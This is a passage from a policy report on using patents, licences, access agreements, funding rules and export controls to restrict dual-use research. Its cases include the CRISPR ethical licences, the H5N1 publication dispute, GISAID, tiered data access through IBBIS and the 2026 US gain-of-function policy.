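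The exception for harm could cancel most of the promise. Crouch notes that OpenAI defines neither "harm" nor "defensively". The law firm MBHB argues in *OpenAI's patent licensing "promise" is not what it seems* (2024) that an ordinary competitor harms OpenAI by taking its customers, and that even a critic might count as harming it. A court could well read the words more narrowly, but a start-up that relied on the promise would have to pay for a lawsuit to find out.

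MBHB also doubts that the pledge binds OpenAI, because it is a statement on a website and not a contract. OpenAI could withdraw it, and a company that later bought the patents might not have to honour it. *OpenAI's patent pledge* (2025) identifies the UK High Court's decision in *Moderna v. Pfizer/BioNTech* as the first judicial analysis of a patent pledge. Moderna had promised in October 2020 not to enforce its COVID-19 vaccine patents during the pandemic, but it narrowed the promise in March 2022, and the pledge did not protect Pfizer and BioNTech after that. OpenAI's pledge gives no dates, so it is harder to know how long anyone can depend on it.

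OpenAI gave up little by making its patent pledge. MBHB counted 11 US patents granted to OpenAI, while Microsoft had received more than 1,800 in 2023. Crouch thinks OpenAI protects its most valuable methods as trade secrets, and a patent pledge does not give others access to undisclosed methods.

The harm exception might also let OpenAI sue someone who used its patented technology to defraud its users. In that respect the pledge resembles a use restriction, although it protects OpenAI and its users rather than the general public.

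### The bans in the CRISPR licences

Biologists have gone further in using patents to forbid particular uses. CRISPR lets them cut and change DNA at a chosen place, cheaply and in almost any organism. It could cure inherited diseases, but people could also use it to alter embryos or whole wild species. An ethical licence is a patent licence that withholds permission for uses the patent owner considers wrong. *The rise of the ethical license* (Guerrini, Curnutte and colleagues, 2017) describes how the Broad Institute used its CRISPR patents in this way before governments had decided what to do about such uses.

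In 2014 the Broad licensed its CRISPR patents exclusively to Editas Medicine for human therapies. Editas agreed not to modify human embryos or germ cells, the cells that pass changes on to future generations. It also agreed not to modify animal cells in order to sell organs for transplant into people.

In September 2016, the Broad Institute licensed CRISPR to Monsanto for use in agriculture, but banned three uses. Rozen, the Broad's chief business officer, explained the reasons in *Licensing CRISPR for Agriculture*. Monsanto may not make gene drives, which cause nearly all of an organism's offspring to inherit a chosen gene, so that the gene spreads through a wild population. A gene drive might stop mosquitoes from carrying malaria, but it might also disrupt an ecosystem. Monsanto also may not create sterile seeds, which would force farmers to buy new seed every year, or modify tobacco for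 the tobacco industry.

The Broad drafted these bans more carefully than BigScience did those in Open RAIL-M. Scientists may still edit tobacco as a laboratory plant or use it to manufacture other products, such as therapeutic proteins. The ban on sterile seeds does not cover plants that are naturally sterile.

The Broad Institute has kept to this approach. Its *Licensing gene editing systems* reports more than 200 non-exclusive licences since 2014 and says the institute does not license its technologies for human germline editing. This restriction covers base editing and prime editing, two newer techniques that change DNA more precisely.

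### Who the bans bind

If a company broke the terms of its licence, the Broad could sue it for breach of contract and probably for patent infringement too. In *General Talking Pictures v. Western Electric* (1938), a manufacturer was licensed to make patented amplifiers for home use but knowingly sold some for use in cinemas. The US Supreme Court held that both the manufacturer and the buyer, who also knew about the limit, had infringed the patent.

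This is a major advantage over copyright, which gave Blizzard no infringement claim against players who broke its ban on bots.

The Broad Institute can also sue a company that uses a patented technique to edit embryos without a licence. The Stanford Law School post *Using Patents as a Gavel* explains that bans on such uses are especially powerful when the patent covers a basic tool, because everyone in the field has to deal with the owner.

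A patent owner can no longer enforce the patent against a particular item once the owner, or a licensee acting within its licence, has sold it. The Supreme Court held in *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017) that this is true even if the seller attached restrictions to the sale. To restrict what customers do with the item, the seller has to rely on a contract, which generally binds only the parties to it (the rule of privity).

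The Broad Institute lets non-profit institutions, unlike companies, use its gene-editing patents for research without a written licence, so most academic users never sign a document that contains the bans.

### Duke's patents on an Alzheimer's test

The Broad is not known to have sued anyone for breaking its ethical terms. The clearest example of enforcement is older and concerns a genetic test. In 1993 a team led by the neurologist Alan Roses at Duke University linked a variant of the APOE gene to Alzheimer's disease. Duke patented testing for the variant and licensed the patents exclusively to Athena Diagnostics. Because many people with the variant never develop the disease, Roses wanted doctors to test only patients already diagnosed with dementia.

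In March 2008 Smart Genetics, which had a sublicence from Athena, began selling the test directly to healthy people who wanted to know their risk. According to Stanford Law School's account, Duke wrote to the company repeatedly, objecting that this broke the licence. Smart Genetics stopped selling the test and had closed by October. When the genetics company 23andMe announced a similar report in 2011, Roses publicly pointed out that Duke had an active patent.

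Duke apparently stopped a use it disapproved of without going to court, but letters are weaker evidence than a judgment, and the small start-up may have had other reasons to close. Duke's power also did not last. In 2012 the Supreme Court's decision in *Mayo v. Prometheus* cast doubt on patents of this type, and in 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed 23andMe to tell customers about their inherited risk of Alzheimer's, a practice Duke had considered unethical. People who had wanted the information in 2008 might reasonably object to a university making that decision for them.

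In *Bioethics of Patents and Licensing*, Ebrahim (2025) treats the Duke and Broad cases as part of a wider trend and argues that owners should base such terms on established bioethical principles, not just their own views.

### Whether the Broad's bans stopped anything

The bans may have prevented projects that nobody has heard of, because companies that obey a licence leave no public trace. But the available evidence about the banned uses does not suggest a large effect. The ban on sterile seeds, for example, forbade something seed companies were already avoiding. Rozen wrote that no company had ever sold such seeds commercially, although the idea was more than 30 years old, and that a United Nations body had recommended a moratorium in 2000.

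The germline ban did not prevent the first births of gene-edited children. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited embryos that became twin girls, to try to make them immune to HIV. The Broad's American patents did not apply in China, and a scientist ignoring medical ethics probably would not have asked for a licence anyway. A Chinese court sent him to prison for illegal medical practice.

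A better test may come from American start-ups. *Start-ups reignite debate over CRISPR embryo editing* (Palmgren, 2025) reports that two companies, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, planned to explore editing human embryos and suggested they would use newer tools such as base and prime editing. The Broad licenses both tools, but not for this purpose. Undark (2026) reports that Manhattan Genomics shut down in March 2026, but its co-founder Cathy Tie blamed a conflict between the founders, not patents. Tie has since started another company with similar aims, Origin Genomics.

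If these companies never edit an embryo for a pregnancy, the Broad may not be the reason. Since 2015 Congress has repeatedly barred the FDA from considering applications for trials of this kind. American patent law also exempts research reasonably related to an application to the FDA, so the Broad might have trouble suing until a company began to sell its service.

### Kevin Esvelt's plan for gene drives

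Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, wanted to use patents to make scientists disclose their plans. In 2014 he worked out, mostly on paper, how to build a gene drive with CRISPR, and he is named on a patent application that Harvard filed. A few months later, a laboratory in California independently had the same idea and used a gene drive to turn fruit flies yellow, with imperfect safety controls. If one fly had escaped, the change might have spread across the country.

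MIT Technology Review's *Stop "Gene Spills" Before They Happen* (2016) describes Esvelt's proposal to require any laboratory that wanted to use the patented technique to publish its plans before doing experiments and follow agreed safety procedures. He also hoped to use Harvard's and MIT's basic CRISPR patents for this purpose. Jacob Sherkow, a patent scholar, said that a patent owner could legally impose such terms but might have to sue scientists to enforce them.

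Esvelt wanted openness because nobody can opt out of a gene drive released where they live. Secrecy could also lead to deaths by making the public less willing to accept a useful gene drive. In *How transparent should gene drive research be?* (2018), he supposed that a gene drive could prevent half of all malaria cases. He calculated that even a 1% chance of secrecy delaying approval by ten years would mean an expected 10 million cases of malaria and 25,000 deaths.

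The plan was legally plausible in the United States, where *Madey v. Duke* left academics with almost no exemption from patents. It would have been weaker in Europe, where the research exemptions are wider. An inventor who has assigned a patent to an employer generally cannot enforce it alone, so Esvelt also needed the universities to cooperate, and few universities would want to sue another university's biologists.

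No one is known to have enforced the plan. In 2018 Esvelt wrote that gene drive researchers still rarely announced their experiments in advance, mainly because they feared that competitors would take their ideas. In *Briefing on Gene Drive Technology* (Esvelt, 2020), he was still asking for a public registry, but he also told the European Parliament that patents had kept gene drives entirely non-profit. That may be true, but it is hard to know how many companies would otherwise have entered a field with so few obvious customers.

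### The human-animal chimera application

Stuart Newman, a biologist at New York Medical College, applied with the activist Jeremy Rifkin for a patent on chimeras, which are embryos and animals that contain both human and animal cells. Newman never intended to make them, and an inventor does not have to build an invention to patent it. The Washington Post (1998) reported that the application covered the creatures and the process for making them, and that Newman's side would use the patent to block anyone who tried to commercialise the process.

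Officials reacted unusually fast. Dowie's *Gods and Monsters* (2004) recounts that on 1 April 1998 the commissioner of patents, Bruce Lehman, publicly announced that the office would never approve the application, although the law required it to stay silent until it had made a decision. In 1999 the office formally rejected the claims, partly because their broadest reading "embraces a human being", according to BioCentury's *PTO turns down Rifkin gambit* (1999). The office also rejected a later version from Newman, quoted in Patently-O's *USPTO* (2005), that was limited to embryos combining human cells with those of a non-primate animal.

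BioSpace's *U.S. Denies Patent For A Too-Human Hybrid* called the final rejection "a victory of sorts", because Newman wanted a precedent that would keep others from profiting from similar inventions. Congress went further in 2011 and banned patents on human organisms. Refusing a patent gives companies less reason to invest in an invention, but it gives nobody the power to stop scientists from making it. In 2017 researchers at the Salk Institute in California reported early pig embryos that contained human cells. A granted patent might have given Newman a claim against work like that.

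The safety group could copy Newman's approach by patenting a harmful use of its method that it does not want to pursue, but other people could learn how to carry out that use from the published patent application.

### The case for private governance

Guerrini and colleagues make the best case for ethical licences. A patent owner can act alone, whereas passing a law requires many people to agree, which may take years. The owner often invented the technology and may foresee its dangers before legislators know it exists. Unlike professional guidelines, a licence can be enforced in court, and the parties can tailor it to one company's work. Guerrini and colleagues also see the patent's expiry as an advantage, because it gives society a long but limited time to decide on permanent rules.

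Sherkow and two co-authors have suggested that patents could also help curb unethical genome editing across borders. The University of Illinois News Bureau's *Use patent law to curb unethical human-genome editing* describes their proposed "ethical thicket" of patents in countries that protect patents well but regulate embryo editing weakly. A clinic that moved to such a country to avoid regulation could still face a patent suit. Sherkow called this a hurdle for bad actors, not a complete solution. Somebody would also have to pay for the patents years before a clinic opened there.

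These arguments are convincing when an owner like the Broad restricts a use that most experts already oppose, but much less so when the owner has a financial interest in the outcome or when people disagree about the use. Guerrini and colleagues acknowledge that restrictions make a licence less valuable, which discourages owners from adding them.

### The case against it

McMahon (2020) objects in *Biotechnology, health and patents as private governance tools* that the Broad is an unusual patent owner. It is a non-profit with a public health mission, while most owners in biotechnology are companies that have to make money. Patent law gives both kinds of owner the same power and subjects neither to much outside supervision.

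McMahon's main example of what can go wrong is Myriad Genetics, which held US patents on two genes linked to breast and ovarian cancer. Myriad sent warning letters to other laboratories, and nine of them stopped offering tests. Patients paid about $2,200 and could not get a second opinion from another provider. After the Supreme Court rejected patents on isolated genes in 2013, competitors offered tests for $995. Myriad used the same legal power that the Broad uses, though not to enforce an ethical restriction.

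In *Governance Choices of Genome Editing Patents*, Scheinerman and Sherkow (2021) add that ethical licences give the public no real say in which uses an owner forbids. They also warn that the owner could quickly reverse its policy. For example, a new director of the Broad could decide that some embryo editing was acceptable, without a vote in any parliament. They suggest that patent owners consult citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen people study a question and make recommendations. This would improve legitimacy, but it would slow decisions, and speed is part of what makes private governance attractive.

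*Ethics, Patents and Genome Editing* (2021) also raises the worry that private bans might make governments feel less urgency to pass laws. It proposes an ethics committee at the World Trade Organization, whose recommendations member countries could choose to impose on patent owners. This would be more accountable than private bans, but countries would first have to amend TRIPS, which they rarely agree to do.

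Expiry looks like a drawback when a patent is used to block harmful uses. The Broad's earliest CRISPR patents should run out in about 2033. Its ban on embryo editing will then have no legal force for the techniques those patents cover, even though their expiry won't make embryo editing any safer.

Rival patents can strengthen or weaken a ban. If a company needs licences from both the Broad and the University of California, either can block the use by refusing. If different techniques would work equally well, the company can license from the owner with fewer ethical restrictions, or use an older gene-editing tool. The CRISPR owners are also still disputing who invented what, and an owner that loses its patent can no longer use it to enforce ethical restrictions. Crowell & Moring's *Implications of CRISPR Dispute on Licensees* reports that in May 2025 the Federal Circuit overturned a ruling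 in the Broad's favour and sent the case back to the patent board.

### CAITE, a shared enforcer for AI

AI researchers who want to restrict uses have the same problem as Esvelt, which is that somebody has to sue. In 2023 Cason Schmit, Jennifer Wagner and Megan Doerr proposed Copyleft AI with Trusted Enforcement (CAITE), which would make a specialised body responsible for enforcement. Schmit and Wagner explain the proposal in *To Ingrain AI Ethics, We Should Get Creative About Copyrights* (Undark, 2023).

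Schmit and Wagner describe a scheme in which developers would release models and datasets under licences that also cover anything built from those models and datasets, as RAIL licences do. Users might have to assess the risks of an application, label deepfakes or report bias. Each developer would hand its enforcement powers to a quasi-governmental regulator, which could issue guidance, recall harmful models and fine offenders. Schmit and Wagner call it a "troll for good", after the companies that buy patents to sue people.

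A university group cannot afford to sue a large AI company, but a shared enforcer representing thousands of developers might. It could also interpret vague terms consistently, which individual licensors cannot do.

The body would be difficult to set up, though. American courts generally don't let the owner of a copyright or patent transfer only the right to sue, so developers might have to give the body ownership or exclusive rights. They might hesitate to do that before knowing who would run it, which Schmit and Wagner left open. Courts also tend to refuse contract terms that punish a breach instead of compensating for a loss, so the body would probably need legislation to fine people. And if it held mainly copyrights in models and datasets, it might have little to enforce, because those copyrights may not exist. It could restrict a published method only if developers also gave it patents.

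Schmit and Wagner hoped that developers who stayed outside the scheme would struggle without the shared models. That depends on most good models being part of it, but developers have since moved towards permissive licences. Nobody is known to have set up the enforcement body. The copyleft half of the idea has had more attention, but the licence that Shanklin and colleagues proposed is mainly meant to encourage open-source AI, not to forbid harmful uses.

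### The patent clause in Open RAIL-M

Open RAIL-M already contains a patent licence, so its use restrictions might extend to a method after all. They would if the patent permission depended on obeying the restrictions and also covered people who used the method without the released model.

The wording leaves unclear whether a user who breaks a use ban loses permission under the patent licence. Only a patent lawsuit by the user expressly ends that licence, so the user could argue that they still have permission. The contributor could answer, as with the copyright grant, that the permission never covered forbidden uses. This answer is stronger for patents than for copyright, because a patent gives its owner control over use. AMD's conditional wording would help the contributor further.

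Open RAIL-M's patent licence covers the model and its accompanying material, not the method in general. A developer who rebuilds the method from the paper neither receives that permission nor accepts the licence's bans. If the contributor owns a patent on the method, it can sue this developer, whether the developer is training a surveillance system or a medical one, because the right to sue comes from the patent and not from Open RAIL-M. If the contributor has no patent, the clause grants nothing and the developer is free to proceed.

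The clause could even work against a contributor who has a patent, because it covers the accompanying code as well as the model, and BigScience exempted that code from the use bans. If the code carries out a patented method, the clause might give users the patent owner's permission to run it for purposes that are forbidden for the model. The safety group should therefore read the clause carefully before releasing training scripts under this licence.

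A group that wants its restrictions to cover the method could write a separate patent licence, free and open to everyone, that permits all uses except the ones it names. Even developers who worked only from the paper would need that licence in any country where the group held a patent, and the licence would not cover the forbidden uses. The group would have to apply for the patent before publishing, pay to maintain it and be prepared to sue. It could also promise never to sue over permitted uses. If it wanted people to rely on that promise, IBM's irrevocable pledge would be a better model than OpenAI's.

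## Dual-use biology: withheld methods, restricted samples and controlled data

A patent owner has to publish the method, so a patent doesn't help when knowing the method is itself dangerous. Biologists face this problem more often than most scientists because some of their work is dual-use, meaning that knowledge useful for preventing a disease could also help someone cause one. A pathogen can spread far beyond where it was released, and a new vaccine may take years, whereas a software company can often fix a flaw within months.

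Research is also easier to control in biology than in computing, because many experiments need physical samples that only a few laboratories hold, and much of the work depends on government grants, which come with conditions. Biologists have therefore tried restrictions that would do little to control a training method anyone can run on rented computers.

### Two papers on bird flu

In 2011 two teams modified the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread more easily between ferrets, which stand in for humans in flu research. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam submitted its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin submitted its paper to *Nature*. Their results could help health officials recognise a dangerous strain in the wild, but critics feared that somebody might use the methods to start a pandemic.

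The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of independent experts, to review both manuscripts. In late 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out details that would let others repeat the experiments. NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* calls this recommendation unprecedented.

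The board could only advise, so it relied on the authors and editors to cooperate. CIDRAP, an infectious-disease news service at the University of Minnesota, reported in *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* that Fouchier's team disagreed with the recommendation but sent *Science* a revised version. *Nature*'s editor, Philip Campbell, recognised the board's motives but thought that flu researchers needed the full details.

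Withholding the methods from the public would have required a system for sharing them with scientists and health officials who had a good reason to see them, and none existed. In February 2012, experts meeting at the World Health Organization (WHO) concluded that such a system would be hard to set up quickly, and favoured publishing both papers in full.

The board reviewed revised manuscripts in March 2012 and changed its mind. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and a vote of 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions. NIH, the US government's medical research agency, said the board had considered clearer manuscripts, advice from flu experts, unpublished epidemiological data and security information. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

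The board's first recommendation therefore delayed the papers by several months but did not keep the methods secret. It may still have been right, since a third of the members who voted opposed publishing Fouchier's paper even after seeing the new evidence.

### An export licence for a manuscript

Fouchier also faced export controls because he worked in the Netherlands. European Union rules require a licence to send certain sensitive technology outside the EU, and the Dutch government decided that these rules covered sending his manuscript to an American journal. According to slides from the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2021), the government thought an export licence was the only instrument it had.

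The rules exempt basic scientific research, and Fouchier argued that his work qualified. He first planned to publish without a licence, although he risked up to six years in prison and $102,000 in fines, according to CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*. He then applied under protest, and the government granted the licence in April 2012.

Erasmus went to court to establish that Fouchier had never needed an export licence. In September 2013 a district court ruled for the government, which meant that Dutch scientists would also need licences to publish similar studies in future (CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*). An appeal court in Amsterdam annulled the ruling on procedural grounds in mid-2015. It held that the lower court should not have taken the case, because Fouchier had already applied for the licence and received it (Arms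 Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research*, 2015). The litigation therefore never settled whether a scientist needs permission to submit such a paper.

The Dutch licence requirement was much stronger than the American board's advice because ignoring it was a crime, but it applied in only one country. If the Netherlands had refused the licence, Kawaoka could still have published his paper, so a refusal would have kept only what was unique to Fouchier's paper from being published.

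### The botulinum sequence

In October 2013 researchers, most of them at the California Department of Public Health, reported what seemed to be the first new type of botulinum toxin in 40 years, found through a case of botulism in a baby. CIDRAP's *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details* reports that the researchers left the toxin's gene sequence out of their two papers so that nobody could make it before an effective antitoxin existed.

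Unlike the H5N1 researchers, this team withheld the information on its own initiative. In *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin*, a letter to the journal that published the team's work, Korch (2014) denied that outside reviewers had recommended withholding the sequence or set conditions on publication. The journalist Helen Branswell reports that the editors felt obliged to tell other scientists about the toxin promptly and planned to add the sequence later. Fouchier asked why the team had not waited for an antitoxin.

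The sequence stayed unpublished for just over a year. In December 2014, scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration released it in another journal, apparently before anyone had published evidence that an existing antitoxin worked, according to ScienceBlog.

The toxin proved less of a threat than the team had feared. GBH's *Worries about unusual botulinum toxin prove unfounded* (2014) reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) tested the antitoxin in the government's emergency stockpile and found that it worked. A CDC scientist guessed that the antitoxin used in the Californian tests had been less potent. Harvard Medical School's *Uncovering Toxin X* calls the supposed new type a false alarm.

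The Californian team's caution was reasonable given its own test results. But the CDC had waited two years for the bacterial strain from the health department that identified it. Faster access might have shown much sooner that a defence already existed, which would have removed the main reason for withholding the sequence.

### Contracts for scarce samples

Laboratories normally send each other strains, cells and other samples under a material transfer agreement, a contract that sets out what the recipient may do with them. Many American universities use a standard version that NIH published in 1995. It limits the sample to teaching and academic research, and forbids the recipient to use it in people without the provider's written consent or to pass it on without permission. It also covers the sample's unmodified descendants, so a laboratory can't escape the terms by growing more cells.

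These terms resemble the use restrictions in a RAIL, and privity limits them in the same way. They are more effective because scientists often cannot get the sample anywhere else. A biologist may be unable to recreate a strain from a description of it, whereas a developer who dislikes a software licence can write new code from the paper. The supplier can also refuse the next request from a laboratory that broke the terms, which is quicker and cheaper than suing.

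The same scarcity lets suppliers delay useful research. Refused requests for materials were a much bigger obstacle than patents for the biomedical researchers surveyed in 2005. Governments can use this power too. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending H5N1 samples to WHO laboratories, objecting that foreign companies used such samples to make vaccines Indonesians might not be able to afford. The complaint was fair, but the refusal made it harder for other countries to track a dangerous virus. WHO's members responded in 2011 with standard contracts in which manufacturers promise something in return for flu samples, such as donated vaccines.

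The scarcity of samples is also becoming less reliable as a means of control. Companies now make DNA to order, so a scientist who has a gene's sequence may not need the original sample. Controlling access to the sequence therefore matters more.

### GISAID's access agreement

GISAID is a non-profit database where laboratories share the genetic sequences of flu viruses, the coronavirus that causes COVID-19 and some other pathogens. Users must register and accept its Database Access Agreement to get the data. They may not pass data to unregistered people, and they must make their best efforts to collaborate with the laboratories that supplied it.

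GISAID's agreement is meant mainly to encourage sharing rather than prevent misuse. A laboratory may hesitate to upload a new sequence if a better-funded rival could analyse it and publish first. Copyright would not protect the sequence, because a natural sequence is a fact, so GISAID relies on a contract and on its power to close accounts. By 2021 it held more than 700,000 coronavirus genomes from over 160 countries, which suggests that many laboratories found the terms reassuring.

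A dispute in March 2023 shows how quickly GISAID can enforce the agreement. The Chinese Center for Disease Control had uploaded unpublished data from samples taken at the Wuhan market linked to many early COVID-19 cases. An international group of scientists downloaded the data and analysed them for evidence about the pandemic's origin. The Chinese scientists complained, and on 21 March GISAID (2023) emailed the group to say that it had suspended their access while it investigated.

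GISAID argued in *Data availability, 21 March 2023* (2023) that publishing an analysis before the Chinese team's own paper would be "scooping" and would breach the duty to collaborate. Members of the group replied that they had tried to collaborate. The Hindu reports that GISAID restored their access the next day after they sent proof, but that some scientists accused it of gatekeeping. The geneticist Francois Balloux was more sympathetic, saying that GISAID had worked hard to win the Chinese agency's trust and might lose future data if it seemed not to protect contributors.

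Both sides had a reasonable concern. Without the agreement's promise of protection, the Chinese data might never have reached GISAID. But the agreement also let a contributor interrupt outside scrutiny of evidence that mattered to the whole world.

Other users have complained about how GISAID uses its power. In Science's *Coronavirus sequence trove sparks frustration* (2021), a dozen scientists described an opaque process for getting access, unexplained interruptions and threatening legal letters. The magazine reported in 2023 that GISAID had cut off researchers who criticised it. GISAID denied this but promised to improve its governance, according to South China Morning Post's *Global virus database GISAID pledges clarity on operations*.

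GISAID has also found a way to trace leaks. In a letter made public in January 2026 with the recipient's name removed, GISAID (2026) says it added unique features to one user's data feed and later found them in data held by people without accounts. In another letter, GISAID (2026) ended a different user's feed and demanded that the user delete the data. These letters give only GISAID's side, but they describe closer monitoring than any RAIL licensor is known to have managed. GISAID can do this because users keep coming back for new data, whereas someone who has downloaded a model's weights may never need the developer again.

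Scientists dissatisfied with GISAID can now use Pathoplexus, an open-source database run by scientists. Think Global Health's *To Finish the Pandemic Agreement, WHO Needs a Trustworthy Viral Database* describes it as growing slowly but potentially a reliable alternative. If enough laboratories move there, GISAID's threat to close an account will matter less.

### Tiered access through IBBIS

In 2012 nobody had a system for giving the H5N1 methods only to people who needed them. A team led by Microsoft's Bruce Wittmann set up a similar system for its own paper, which *Science* published in October 2025.

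The paper concerned the software that DNA suppliers use to check orders for dangerous genes. Wittmann's team used AI to generate more than 75,000 redesigned versions of hazardous proteins, entirely on computers, and found that the software often failed to recognise them. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* explains that the researchers kept the problem confidential while they spent ten months working with suppliers and biosecurity organisations on a fix. They announced the problem only after suppliers had widely adopted the fix, much as security researchers do with software flaws. The improved software still missed a small fraction of the redesigned proteins.

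Microsoft consulted government agencies and biosecurity experts about what to publish. Some wanted full openness so that other researchers could reproduce the work, while others wanted restraint. The team published the general findings and gave the sensitive data and code to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit.

IBBIS has sorted the restricted material into several tiers by potential hazard, from low-risk summaries to the most sensitive software. A scientist who requests material must tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and how they plan to use it. A committee of biosecurity experts then decides whether the scientist and the project are legitimate. Before receiving anything, approved users sign an agreement that is tailored to their request and includes a promise of confidentiality.

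IBBIS can declassify material when the risk falls, although Microsoft gives no fixed date. Another trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS closed, and Microsoft has given IBBIS an endowment to pay for the work permanently. These arrangements address a weakness of the botulinum case, where access to the strain depended on the health department that had found it.

It is too early to judge how well the scheme works. As of December 2026, neither IBBIS nor Microsoft is known to have published how many scientists have applied, how many the committee refused or how long it takes to decide. Those figures would help show whether independent scientists can check the results in practice.

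Outside experts mostly welcomed the approach. In WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*, the microbiologist Arturo Casadevall praised the effort to correct known weaknesses. But he pointed out that nobody had made the redesigned proteins to test whether they were harmful, and that biological weapons treaties might prevent such a test. The size of the danger, and therefore the benefit of restricting the data, remains uncertain.

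James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a large DNA supplier, said his company had referred fewer than five orders to the police in ten years. This suggests that attempted misuse is rare, though suppliers cannot count orders that their software missed. Even rare misuse could be serious enough to justify some inconvenience for legitimate researchers, provided the people defending against it can still get the data.

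Microsoft presents the scheme as a model for other fields. The safety group could publish the general idea of its training method and let an independent committee release the code and detailed settings to vetted researchers who have signed a contract. A company could still try to rebuild the method from what the group published.

### American funding rules since 2025

Governments can also stop dangerous research before there is anything to publish. The United States has mostly done this by attaching conditions to grants.

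A new federal policy on dual-use research was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order giving the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order also suspended federal funding for work that might make pathogens more dangerous. In September, Reason (2025) reported that the White House had missed the deadline. It released the replacement on 28 July 2026.

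The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. This means work that makes a biological agent more harmful, easier to spread or harder to treat, for example, and that could have serious consequences for society. The ban also covers recreating extinct pathogens and making mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of life's normal molecules. Earlier rules relied on lists of particular pathogens, but the new definition can apply to any pathogen.

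If a project only might produce such a result, the applicant and a committee at their institution must assess its risks and benefits. A single independent federal body then reviews the project, normally within 90 days, and advises the funding agency. Scientists who find during a project that they may have produced such a result must stop work immediately and report it within 24 hours.

The policy works largely through contracts. Agencies must write its rules into every life sciences grant, and recipients must agree that their compliance is material to the government's decision to pay them. A scientist who lies about a project could therefore face a fraud claim. An institution that breaks the rules may lose its current funding and become ineligible for new life sciences funding for up to five years. A university with hundreds of grants has much more to lose from these penalties than from a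 suit over a RAIL.

The policy does not forbid anyone from publishing a finished result, but an approved project may come with conditions on how researchers share information, such as telling a journal about the risks before submitting a paper. The policy also suggests that journals consider stricter review for such papers.

Privately funded research is mostly outside the ban. Institutions that take federal money must report risky work they do with other funding, but according to the policy, stopping all such research would require new legislation. Purely computational work is also exempt unless it involves a foreign country or organisation on a US list of concern. The policy applies once scientists propose to make a computer-designed agent in a laboratory.

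Some scientists who want stricter regulation still dislike the wording. The Chinese news site Huxiu, in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), reports that the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch thought the policy could be too loose or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, expected it to discourage infectious-disease research in general. According to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology warned that the ban would make it harder to respond to future outbreaks.

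The government's earlier suspensions support some of these worries. Huxiu reports that 40 projects paused in 2025 would stay paused, and that about half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Some antibody research with no direct connection to a pathogen also stopped. The suspension lasts until agencies issue guidance and set up the new reviews. The review body was due in October 2026 and the guidance in November, but it is unclear whether the government met either deadline.

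### Proposals to control training data

Because the policy leaves most computational work unrestricted, some researchers want separate controls on the data used to train biological AI models. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) points out that computing power and code are widely available, but detailed experimental data on pathogens is expensive to produce. The teams that rebuilt AlphaFold 3 could train on decades of public protein structures. Restricting the most sensitive new data would make it harder to build a dangerous biological model in the same way.

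There is some evidence that controlling access to virus data could limit what biological AI models can do. Two such models performed worse on tasks involving viruses when their developers left virus data out of training. One of them improved at these tasks after researchers trained it further on virus data. Leaving out the data is therefore weak protection for an open model if anyone can download the data and train the model on it.

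Bloomfield and colleagues propose five Biosecurity Data Levels. The lowest, BDL-0, would contain the vast majority of biological data and have no restrictions. BDL-1 would cover general data about viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and users would have to accept managed access and logging. Higher levels would require proof of identity, then approval of each use. BDL-4 would cover data on changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than their natural forms, and users would have to pass screening to get access.

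For the top two levels, scientists would run their code on the data inside secure computing facilities, and staff would check the results before releasing them. Facilities could also forbid users to take away the weights of a model trained on high-hazard data. Keeping the data inside a facility gives more control than a licence, because users who never receive a copy cannot pass it on. Health researchers in England already study patient records this way, but training large AI models would need much more computing power. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for a shared facility so that small laboratories can afford to comply.

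They also try to avoid the mistakes of earlier systems. NIH committees that control access to human genetic data can take months to answer a request, and scientists have little chance to appeal. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write precise rules, guarantee response times and allow appeals. The rules would cover private companies as well as grant recipients. Officials would lift restrictions on data about a pathogen causing a major outbreak, because vaccine developers need such data quickly.

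The plan covers only newly created data, so data that is already public would stay public. It also assumes that a model needs specialised experimental data to acquire dangerous abilities. Bloomfield and colleagues admit that some models already predict from genetic sequences alone how well viruses will thrive. If future models can learn enough from ordinary sequences, the board would have to restrict far more data or accept that its controls no longer worked.

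Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, also supports tiered access but says nobody yet knows how broad the controls must be. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes controlling access to the AI tools themselves, which would also let providers oversee how people use them. This could help where the training data is already public, but only for tools that developers have not released for download.

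Either approach would need support from other countries with advanced laboratories. Otherwise a scientist refused access in the United States could use similar data or tools published elsewhere, while American researchers working on vaccines would still have to wait for approval.

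## Export controls and secrecy orders on research

Governments can restrict research they did not fund, and can punish people who never agreed to the restrictions. Their main tool is export control, which makes it a crime to send certain technology abroad without a licence. The United States can also order an inventor to keep a patent application secret. Most of these powers stop applying to information once it is public, so a government, like a researcher relying on a confidentiality agreement, usually has to act before the paper comes out.

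### What counts as an export

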